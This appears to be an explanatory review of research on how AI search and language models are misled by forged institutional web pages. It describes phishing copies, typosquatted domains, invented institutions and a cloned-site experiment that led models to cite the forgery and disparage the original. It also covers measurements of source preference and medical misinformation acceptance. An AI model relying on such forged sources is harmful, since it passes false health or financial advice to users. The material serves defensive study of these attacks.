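# Whether language models can be trained to resist authority cues from impersonated institutional sources

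## What is an impersonated institutional source, and how often does one reach users through AI search?

An impersonated institutional source is a page or document made to look as if it came from an institution that did not issue it, such as a fake bank login page. For most of the web's history, these forgeries were meant to fool people who viewed them directly, but now a language model often reads the page first. A language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to produce more text, and many chatbots built on these models search the web before they answer. If the search turns up a forged copy of a hospital's or government agency's site, the forgery can shape the answer without the user ever seeing the page.

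Forgers rely on authority cues, which are features that suggest text comes from a trusted institution, such as its name, logo, official style or web address. Forgers can exploit these cues because anyone can type an institution's name, but the cues are usually good evidence. A hospital's name above a paragraph about a medicine is a good reason to prefer that paragraph to an anonymous forum post, and a model that ignored such names would give worse answers.

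Many people now use AI to find information. *Can you trust AI?* (Laughlin) reports that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults surveyed by the consumer organisation Which? in September 2025 use AI to search the web. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 700 million users of generative AI in China by mid-2026, 76% of whom say they use it to answer questions.

An invented hospital, Riverside, has a website at riverside-hospital.example. Its page on warfarin, a blood-thinning medicine, warns patients not to take ibuprofen without asking a doctor, because taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. Somebody then sets up riverside-hospitai.example, with an "i" in place of the final "l", copies the hospital's pages and logo, and replaces the warning with a claim that ibuprofen is safe. A patient asks a chatbot what Riverside Hospital advises.

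### From question to answer

Most chatbots that search use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model answers with them in its input. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides a RAG system into a knowledge database, which may hold snapshots of web pages; a retriever, which finds the entries most relevant to the query; and a generator, usually a language model, which writes the answer. The patient's question passes through five steps.

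1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks the queries up in its index and returns candidate pages, each with a title, an address and a line or two of text.
3. The system ranks the candidates and keeps a handful. Authority cues first count here. The words "Riverside Hospital" in a title match a question about Riverside Hospital, and the copy matches as well as the original because it has the same words.
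4. Software fetches the chosen pages, usually discards layout and pictures, and pastes the remaining text into the model's input alongside the question. The logo drops out. A line such as "official website of Riverside Hospital" stays in. The address may come along as a short string of characters, or the system may omit it.
5. The model writes a single answer from the pages, and the system attaches links.

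Luo and colleagues write the process as M(Q ∥ S(Q)) = R, where the model M receives the query Q joined to the search results S(Q) and returns the response R. An attacker who publishes a page that the search picks up changes S(Q) to S′(Q), and so changes the response to R′, without altering the model or the query. A search agent, which is a language model that chooses its own searches and decides which pages to open, may repeat this process several times, so a phrase from a forged page in the first round can become a search term in the second.

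Provenance is where a document came from and who issued it, as distinct from what the document claims. The system can lose it at the fourth step, where the page's account of its own origin and the address the software fetched it from join the same stream of words. The fifth step loses more, since one paragraph may blend several pages. In most of the products that Luo and colleagues tested, users have to click to see the full list of pages consulted. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025) reports that AI answers often omit the verified domains and search snippets that people once relied on to judge a result. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* describes an authoritative conversational tone that makes accurate and inaccurate information hard to tell apart.

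### What a web address proves

The registrable domain, the part of a web address that an owner registers, is the only part that identifies who controls the address. It consists of a public ending, such as .com or .co.uk, and the single label to the left of it. In patients.riverside-hospital.example/warfarin, the registrable domain is riverside-hospital.example. The owner can put anything before or after it, so riverside-hospital.pills.example belongs to whoever owns pills.example, even though it begins with the hospital's name.

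A trusted name can also appear at the end of an address. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) documents addresses of the form malicious-page.com/redirection-to/trusted-page.com, where the trusted name after the slash looks like the destination. The address still belongs to whoever registered malicious-page.com. Misspellings and added words change the registrable domain itself, so reading the address correctly does not help a reader who doesn't know the real domain.

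The registrable domain doesn't always show who published a page. Some domain owners let strangers publish under their name. Netcraft found that the AI search engine Perplexity's top link for logging in to the bank Wells Fargo was a fake login page on Google's free page-hosting service. The page's registrable domain was google.com, although Google had not written it. Domains also change hands. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025) describes fraudsters who buy a scientific journal's expired domain and use it to host a counterfeit of the journal. Anyone relying on a list of trusted domains drawn up before the sale would then trust the counterfeit.

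### Four cases

The term "fake source" covers four different situations, and checking the web address reliably catches only one of them.

| Case | At Riverside | Result of checking the registrable domain |
|---|---|---|
| Copied institution | riverside-hospitai.example reproduces the hospital's pages and changes the advice | Exposes the copy, if the checker knows the hospital's true domain |
| Invented institution | A "Riverside Institute for Safe Medicines", which does not exist, gives the advice on its own site | Settles nothing, since there is no original to compare |
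| Hacked genuine site | An intruder plants the advice on riverside-hospital.example | Passes |
| Genuine body that is wrong | The hospital's own staff publish the mistaken advice | Passes |

Impersonations of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provide real examples of both the first case and the last. InfoEpi Lab, a newsletter, found that the domain realcdc.org was registered on 23 January 2025. It led to a near-replica of the CDC's vaccine-safety pages that cited misinformation linking vaccines to autism. The site used CDC logos and linked to the agency's active social media accounts, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Impostor CDC Site Hosted by Nonprofit Once Led by RFK Jr* (2025). Its host was Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was by then the US health secretary. The New York Times' *Kennedy Instructs Anti-Vaccine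 Group to Remove Fake C.D.C. Page* reports that Kennedy told the group to take the page down after the newspaper asked about it. One of the page's addresses was cdc.chdstaging.org, which begins with the agency's initials but has chdstaging.org as its registrable domain.

In November of the same year, a similar message appeared on the CDC's genuine site, according to KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025). The new text stated in part that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. KFF Health News cited 25 or more large studies that show no link, and reported that nobody had asked the CDC's own developmental disability group for input. Checking the registrable domain would have blocked the March page but not the November one, because the November page was on the CDC's real site. Training against impersonation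 would not help in that case either. A model could have noticed the error only by weighing the agency's page against the studies.

Fake websites of public and scholarly bodies are not rare. The Russian influence campaign Doppelganger cloned the websites of European newspapers and the French foreign ministry. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* describes cloned journal sites that sometimes rank above the originals on Google. It also describes a few whose articles got into bibliographic databases. But no AI search tool is known to have cited the imitation CDC page, and the journal cases concern ordinary search.

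An invented institution can be harder to dismiss than a copy of a real one. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes checking a Texas businessman's company, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, shortly before publishing an investigation of him. The company was legally registered, and its website listed more than 850 employees, six storage hubs around the world and a chief executive with twenty years in the industry. Elliott briefly feared having missed a multinational business. The domain did belong to the company named on it, but the website's content was made up. The executives left no trace online, and the company's listed phone numbers matched those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. Chatbots also fail to detect invented companies. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones*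 (2026) reports an experiment by Fractl, a marketing agency, in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, a figure that reflects the worst result rather than the typical one.

Of the four, hacked sites get the least coverage in the research. Luo and colleagues excluded them from their collection of harmful pages whenever they identified a harmless main domain on which hackers had created a page or subdomain. This kept their data clean, but it means their results don't show how AI search handles a forged notice on an institution's real website.

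### Two ways to fail

A model makes a false acceptance when it relies on an impersonated source as if it were genuine, and a false rejection when it refuses or discounts a genuine institutional source as if it were forged. It resists impersonation when it makes few errors of either kind. Avoiding only one kind is trivial, since a model could avoid false acceptances by rejecting every source, or false rejections by accepting every source.

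Luo and colleagues produced both errors in one experiment. They built a website about invented species to serve as the official source. About three weeks later, they built a second one to serve as the phisher's copy, with the same name but .org in place of .com. They added "(Official Website)" to the copy's title, reversed some of the facts (a "Least Concern" species became "Critically Endangered"), and posted a notice on it that the .com site was untrustworthy. They then queried Perplexity, running it on each of eight language models in turn. With all eight, the answers identified the copy as the authentic source and attached warnings to the original. With six, the answers drew only on the copy.

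This is nearly the same as the Riverside problem, but the test conditions favoured the forger. Both sites were new, so neither had the years of links and mentions that would help a search engine, or a model relying on memory, recognise a real hospital. The test also used one search product and models that their makers have since replaced.

The same researchers built a defence that checks the links in an answer with a detector trained on features of web addresses, then rewrites the answer with warnings. It dealt with around 83% of the high-risk responses, but it also labelled 34.42% of harmless addresses as malicious.

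### How often it happens

Most of the counts come from companies that sell protection against what they count. Netcraft sells the detection and removal of fraudulent sites, Podqi sells brand protection, and Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Their commercial interest is a reason to look closely at what they chose to count, though it doesn't make the figures false.

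Netcraft's 2025 study asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using phrases such as "I lost my bookmark". It reported that 34% of the 131 hostnames they suggested (full site names, including any prefix) did not belong to the brand. The 34% is actually a share of the 97 registrable domains behind those hostnames. The brands owned 64 of these domains, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. Each domain counts once, however often the models suggested it. The wrong addresses were not impersonated sources, since the models answered from memory, without a search, and most of those addresses led nowhere.

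Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, tested whether attackers register the nonexistent web addresses that models invent. The researchers put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models released in 2025 and collected 2.1 million distinct addresses. Threat-intelligence systems flagged 13,229 of these, or 0.61%, as malicious, and about 37% did not exist. The team then watched for registrations. On 18 February 2026, the models produced an address for a national postal service's app. On 10 April, somebody registered the domain and used it for a convincing clone of the service that offered a malicious Android app. In the cases where the models produced an address before anyone registered it, registration followed 18 to 51 days later.

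Those cases do not show that the attackers got the names from a model. A swindler could easily think of adding "app" to a postal service's name. In a case involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the fraudulent registration came eleven months before the models generated the same name. Unit 42 describes models and criminals arriving independently at the same names. Its prompts were adversarial, written to elicit made-up addresses, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. Its estimate of 250,000 unregistered domains open to attackers is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which only about 87,600 of the non-existent addresses had an unregistered root domain. The larger number may include domains that somebody already owns.

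The most useful count for AI search comes from Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). In June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as "How do I access my account online?" about several of the world's largest banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. About 49 answers (1.7%) included at least one malicious link, and about 58 of the links (0.28%) were malicious. These links led to live sites that attackers controlled. Copilot's first link in one answer was a fake Wells Fargo login page on a misspelled domain, and a question about Kohl's official website brought up a fake Kohl's shop.

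When malicious links are this rare, most of the links a detector rejects may be harmless. At Netcraft's rate, 28 of every 10,000 links are malicious. If the detector that Luo and colleagues built made errors as often as it did in their test, it would flag about 3,430 of the 9,972 harmless links. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless links would still flag about 100.

Podqi's figures are higher, partly because of how the study defines a risky site. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the study collected 6,795 answers about 151 brands in two rounds in September 2026. The questions were about where to buy a brand's goods and whether it had regional websites. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The study counted shops posing as the brand, sellers of suspected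 counterfeits and abandoned domains as risky, and it included answers that mentioned such a site only to warn against it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% steered the shopper away. Since about 9% of all answers included a risky site, about one answer in twenty recommended one. Perplexity called one unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods.

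The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% within a month, between Podqi's two rounds. Any one figure therefore applies only to the time it was measured, and a drop that fast may be due as much to changes in the search index as to changes in the models.

Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, has published individual cases but not how often they occur. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports Ask Silver's finding that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to clones of the websites of two British retailers, Dunelm and Russell & Bromley. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next absorbed it, so customers were still searching for a shop that no longer had an official website. Clones with names such as "russellandbromleylondon" took that website's place.

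Two academic studies report larger numbers, but both started from topics where bad pages were already known to exist. Luo and colleagues took 100 malicious websites, extracted keywords from each, and searched for those keywords on seven AI search engines. They found that 47% of the responses were risky, including cases where the malicious site appeared only in the list of pages consulted. In 34% of responses, the answer itself cited a malicious site. When the keywords were rephrased as an ordinary question, the number of ChatGPT Search answers that cited a malicious site without warning fell from 12 in 100 to 5, though the number rose for some other engines. Tang and colleagues mapped a network of Chinese accounts that pose as news outlets or experts and publish paid articles so that AI assistants will recommend the clients. They asked nine assistants the questions that the articles target,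 and between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages cited came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts the researchers identified, while the upper one counts every page that names the client, including genuine coverage. Because both studies looked at topics that forgers had already targeted, they don't show how common such targeting is.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns banks and shops. Unit 42 included health care and government among its 913 brands but reported only combined totals, and none of the other counts covers hospitals, regulators or public health agencies as a group. Netcraft found in 2025 that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global ones, and in Podqi's test risky links came up about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. A local hospital like Riverside has more in common with a credit union than with Wells Fargo, which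 suggests a rate above Netcraft's 1.7% wherever a copy exists. But there are probably far fewer copies of health institutions' sites to find, because a false page about warfarin doesn't directly earn its author money the way a fake shop does.

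## How much weight do models give to an institution's name?

A forged page in a model's input affects the answer partly through what it claims and partly through whose name it carries. Real hospital pages and forum posts also differ in wording, length and accuracy, so researchers isolate the name's effect by keeping the content the same, changing only the attribution, and measuring how much the answer changes. The size of that change is the model's source preference, a term that describes a shift in probabilities and doesn't imply an inner attitude.

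### Measuring the effect of a name

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, show a model two small tables that disagree about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and ask whether answer A or answer B is right. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. They do this first with no sources shown (context C), and again with table A attributed to one source and table B to another (context C′). Source preference is the difference:

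SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Suppose that without sources a model gives "A" a probability of 0.36 and "B" 0.24, with the rest spread over other words. Rescaling to exclude the other words gives P(A | C) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. The researchers then attribute table A to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, and the probabilities become 0.63 and 0.27. P(A | C′) is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70, so SP is +0.10. The model now favours A by 70 to 30, but only 10 points of that 70 came from the names, because it already gave A 60 without them. A negative SP would mean that the names had shifted the model towards B.

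The researchers average this figure over all their pairs of tables. They run every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer for its position alone.

### Invented institutions and repeated claims

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts concerned fictional people, places, products and organisations, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The researchers also made up the sources by attaching typical newspaper and agency names to invented towns, generating usernames at random, and combining common first names and surnames.

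All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals last, whether ordinary people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

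The correct answer to these questions was that nobody could tell, because both facts were equally plausible. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models gave it a low probability, and the same ranking appeared in 11 of the 13 models.

The agencies did not exist, so no model could have learned how accurate they were. Any weight models gave them came from the wording of their names. The same applies to the invented "Riverside Institute for Safe Medicines", although the experiment didn't include medical institutes.

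The ranking was also easy to overturn. The researchers tested three arrangements in which one government table was set against a social media claim that appeared more than once. They measured how far the average source preference moved from its value without the extra support.

| Social media side | Average shift (points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching tables from two accounts | 33.90 | Social media |
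| The same table twice from one account | 30.04 | Social media |
| One table headed by both accounts | 6.17 | Government |

The models mostly responded to repeated text, a tendency known as repetition bias. One account repeating itself moved them almost as far as two accounts did, although the repetition added no evidence. When two accounts were named above a single table, the models barely moved, even though this was a real majority. Some movement towards a majority is reasonable, because two independent witnesses are better evidence than one. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning later reduced the effect sharply in one small model.

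A forger could easily exploit this by posting the altered warfarin page at several addresses. The experiment doesn't measure how well that would work in a real search, because the models saw bare tables and answered with a single letter, without written reasoning.

### Names that models already know

Real institutions also have reputations, which models pick up from their training text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, all from 2024 and 2025. The researchers showed each model two versions of a news story or research paper with the same meaning, tagged them with different real outlets, and asked which was better. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another. They also changed their preferences by subject. Models chose the version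 tagged with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers.

The same researchers then replaced the outlets' names with their web addresses and social media handles. Many models ranked the outlets similarly under each form, provided the address or handle resembled the name. When it didn't, a model's preference could nearly disappear. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its genuine handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this reliance on resemblance, since a made-up handle can resemble a trusted name more closely than the real one does. They did not test any forged names, but it is natural to infer from their results with genuine variants that models would also trust forgeries that resemble the name.

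The researchers also tested the models on real journalism, using 3,855 news events for which the site AllSides had collected one article each from the left, the centre and the right. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models' choices largely followed the names, so right-leaning articles did well when labelled as coming from a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

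A similar effect appears in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of news articles in which only the masthead changed, and asked seven such models whether each came from a credible source. They scored the answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", so zero means the two were equally likely. In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *The New York Times* scored +6.32 and the *National Enquirer* −4.59 for the same articles. The ranking of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but there were only eight outlets, so the uncertainty around that figure is wide.

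The researchers then varied the evidence as well. One version of each article cited named people and public records, and the other cited anonymous sources in sensational language. Changing the outlet moved the main model's judgement 1.79 times as much as changing the evidence did. The model still rated a sensational article with anonymous sources as credible under a respected masthead, but not a well-sourced article under a tabloid's. Five of the seven models gave the outlet more weight than the evidence. In the main model, the outlet's name, logo and bare domain could each produce this effect, but a named author, a quoted authority or a formal layout could not.

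To find where in the network this happens, Liao and Cao used activation patching. They ran the model on two screenshots that differed only in the masthead, copied the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run's credibility judgement shifted towards the first's. Copying the early layers had almost no effect. The judgement began to transfer at layer 19 of 28 and was largely formed by layer 21. Evidence quality acted through the same layers, but with a weaker signal. Pushing the internal state away from "credible" along the direction they had identified cut the outlets' advantage by 41%, which is good evidence that the model uses this signal rather than merely containing it.

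These eight outlets are well known, and models do much worse with a broader set. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, for a number, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a given year. They then told the model that a named news site had given a different figure, and asked again. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable and from popular to obscure. How far a model changed its answer barely depended on the site's reliability. Popularity mattered about twice as much, but its effect was also small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting true corrections, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

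The two results may differ because rating an outlet is a different task from revising an answer. Fame probably matters too. A model's training data contains a great deal about the *National Enquirer* and very little about most regional hospitals. For a hospital like Riverside, the model may have little information beyond the word "hospital".

### Judging a source from its address

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether models judge a web domain's authority better when they see text from the site as well as its name. Five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models from 2024 and 2025 judged domains first from the name alone and then with the text added. The paper compared their judgments with PageRank, a Google measure that scores a site by the links it receives from other important sites.

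Adding text often made the models' judgements worse. When Qwen3-32B scored ten domains together, adding text lowered the correlation between its ranking and PageRank from 0.74 to 0.63. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suggest that authority is different from fluent or detailed writing, and that ten excerpts at once spread the model's attention and draw it towards style. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that the Qwen3 models did about as well or slightly better with text when they scored one domain at a time.

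Text also helped when two domains had nearly equal PageRank. Qwen3-32B correctly picked the more authoritative of two such domains 37% of the time from their names and 73% of the time with text. Because 37% is below the 50% expected from guessing, it is hard to know how much of the gain reflects an ability to judge authority from text.

A copied page is a harder case than any of these. Its text is the hospital's own, apart from the altered warning, so a model can't detect the copy by its style. PageRank is also a poor guide to the authority of small institutions. The researchers acknowledge that some highly authoritative official sites score low because few other sites link to them.

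### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Even a model that can tell good sources from bad may not use that knowledge when it answers. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, generated documents in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* to Reddit, fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy tracts. Each document carried a source label and described fictional agencies, crimes or disasters. All the models could say which sources were better, and the instructions told them to disregard untrustworthy ones. The researchers then set three tasks:

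- **A single bad source.** Only an unreliable document contained the answer, so the right response was "I don't know". GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 repeated the unreliable answer more than 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the source.
- **A contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document gave different answers. With *Britannica* against fan fiction, GPT-4o failed to give *Britannica*'s answer 24.3% of the time, and o3 only 2.8%.
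- **A summary.** The model wrote a factual summary with both documents in its input. Details from the fan fiction got into 29.5% of GPT-4o's summaries when the other source was *Britannica*, 48.7% of o3's and 6.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, used information about a source's reliability more consistently in their answers. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that these models did much better on all three tasks, but their figures support this mainly for contradictions. o3 did worse than GPT-4o on summaries and no better on the first task. A contradiction forces a model to choose between sources, which may prompt it to compare them. For one summary, Gemini's reasoning included a note that fan fiction is creative writing and a call for caution, but the finished text still named a grant programme that existed only in the story. The patient's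 question about warfarin resembles the first task if the search returns the forged page and nothing that disagrees with it.

The gap persists in some later models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on claims backed by statistics that the described study could not have produced. Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time it was asked to review one such claim on its own. When claims of this kind appeared in a workplace chat where the other sources disagreed with them, Opus 4.5 moved an average of 67% of the way from the other sources' estimate to the claim's, compared with 68% when the statistics were valid.

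Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues compared their models' stated and observed preferences in 195 cases. The stated preference was usually in the same direction as the observed one but stronger. In 38 cases, however, it was significantly in the opposite direction.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. The best recent evidence on the effect of the source alone is *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026), in which 12 models searched the web and chose products, hotels or academic papers. The newest models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash, all from 2026. The researchers identified each source by its registrable domain and compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in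 the results.

Every model favoured some domains and avoided others. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. The preference could outweigh quality. In some pairs, the item from a favoured domain met one requirement fewer than the item from a disfavoured one. When an agent chose only one of the two, it took the worse item 68% of the time in the median case, compared with 2% when the better item came from the favoured domain.

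Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the name by swapping the sources while keeping the titles and content fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a product 27 points more often when it was attributed to a favoured source, and a paper 14 points more often. In a separate test, they hid the web addresses and the source names in the text, then restored them in stages. In nine of eleven models, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the effect. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

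This result is worrying because the forger of riverside-hospitai.example imitates a real hospital's address. But the study used genuine addresses, many of them very familiar, and most of its sources were shops and travel sites. It doesn't show whether a model gives a misspelled hospital address as much weight as the real one.

The name mattered more when the content left out information. If a request specified a price and the listings didn't give one, some models assumed that their favoured retailer was cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points.

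Newer models vary widely in how often they cite misinformation or conspiracy articles. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit published in November, measured this in six models. With no stored information about the user, Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 24% of its answers, Sonnet 5.5 in 26% and Fable 5.1 in 6%. The three OpenAI models, which included GPT-6 Astra, never did. When Opus 5.5 had a stored note that the user distrusted mainstream media, it cited them in 54% of its answers. The audit didn't hold the content fixed, so these figures don't measure source preference, and a model can cite an article in order to criticise it. But the figures show that a result for one company's models may not apply to another's.

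### Telling a model to ignore the name

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be swayed by the source, but the results conflict. In the AllSides test, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any particular news source. This had little effect, and in some cases it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, and this changed their choices by less than 1.5 points. But Liao and Cao cut the outlets' advantage by 89% with one sentence telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet.

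The instruction that worked may have done so because it also gave the model something else to rely on. Other results fit this explanation. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Song and colleagues had more success when they told models that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap, which reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. But these experiments used different models and tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive. Telling a model that a retailer is usually cheap also replaces one assumption about that retailer with another, and it requires knowing in advance which retailer the model disfavours.

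Telling a model to ignore names would be the wrong remedy for impersonation, even if it worked perfectly. The patient asked what Riverside Hospital advises, and a model can't answer that without considering who wrote the page.

### Is deferring to institutions a mistake?

Giving weight to a source's apparent authority is usually reasonable. Yao and colleagues collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. When Qwen3-14B answered from all ten pages, it was right 58% of the time. When it first scored the pages by their addresses alone and kept only the one that looked most authoritative, it was right 77% of the time. When it kept the page most relevant to the question instead, it was right 52% of the time. The set of questions is small, but filtering by authority improved accuracy in all five models. In a survey of 299 Americans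 who use language models, Ashkinaze and colleagues found majority support for giving more weight to reliable sources.

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are desirable. Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but add that lobbyists and political interests can capture an institution, and that marginalised people's accounts are sometimes more credible than the official one. The vaccine page that appeared on the CDC's genuine site in November 2025 shows that an institution can become less reliable while keeping the name people learned to trust.

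Models sometimes defer to a source even when its stated accuracy shows that they shouldn't. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading an independent predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its answer should have no effect. If the predictor is right 0% of the time, its answer must be wrong. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases.

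With an institution, the right amount of deference depends on how often the name is genuine. Let g be the share of pages bearing the hospital's name that really come from the hospital, r the share of genuine pages that are right, and f the share of forged pages that are right. The chance that a page bearing the name is right is then:

gr + (1 − g)f

Suppose that 98% of the hospital's pages are right and that forged pages are always wrong. If 99% of the pages bearing the hospital's name are genuine, such a page is right about 97% of the time, and a model should prefer it to a forum post that is right 70% of the time. If the search returns the real page and one forged copy, only half the pages are genuine and the figure drops to 49%, so the model should prefer the forum post. With these numbers, the forum post is more reliable whenever fewer than about 71% of the pages bearing the hospital's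 name are genuine.

None of these experiments tests whether models adjust for g. Khan and colleagues, and Liao and Cao, put a respected outlet's name on an article that wasn't its own, but gave the model no reliable way to detect the false attribution. A model that followed the name was using a cue that is usually right. A forged hospital page may have a detectable flaw, such as a web address that differs from the real one by a single letter.

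## Do models believe false content more readily when it looks official?

In the tests of source preference, usually neither answer was known to be wrong, so choosing the one with the more official name did no obvious harm. But the forged warfarin page makes a false claim, and a model may know enough medicine to reject it. Several research teams have tested whether models are more likely to accept false content when it looks official. "Believe" here means only that a model judges a claim correct or repeats it as true.

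### False advice in hospital notes

The best-known study is by Omar and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, and it appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release, mentions only nine models and over a million prompts. The false claims came from three collections:

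- real discharge notes from an intensive care database, with one false recommendation that two physicians had added to each
- 140 health rumours that physicians picked from more than 760 posts on public forums
- 300 short invented cases that physicians wrote and checked

One altered note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, says in HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that doing this instead of going to an emergency room could be fatal.

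The neutral version of the prompt was an instruction to find any incorrect medical information. Models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 such prompts, or 31.7%. The rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* quotes Nadkarni giving a slightly higher figure for the notes, almost 47%. Because the prompt included an instruction to look for errors, a model that simply summarises a note for a patient might miss more.

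The models differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model, accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were usually below 25%. Science-Based Medicine reports that medically fine-tuned models often did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but Dennstädt explains in *Medical False Statements* that it refused almost every question. The study's main measure counts only false acceptances, so a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score.

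### Why the gap proves less than it seems to

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is weak evidence for this, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. The three collections were separate, although Science-Based Medicine says the researchers rewrote the same claims in different styles.

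The forum rumours included the use of rectal garlic and the idea that certain foods work as well as prescription blood thinners. The discharge notes had less obvious errors, such as advice to avoid citrus before laboratory tests or to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. A model's training text probably contains many rebuttals of popular health myths and very few of an invented detail about a laxative. Models could therefore have accepted more of the false advice in the notes even if the official style had no effect on them. The invented cases also support this explanation, since physicians wrote them to be clinically realistic, yet models accepted few of the false claims in them.

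In a better comparison, the researchers presented each claim again in ten rhetorical framings. Eight of the framings lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. Saying that many people agreed with the claim cut acceptance to 11.9%, perhaps because models have learned to associate such appeals with bad arguments. The other two framings raised acceptance, to 35% when a senior clinician endorsed the claim and to 34% when the claim came with a warning that ignoring the advice would have serious consequences.

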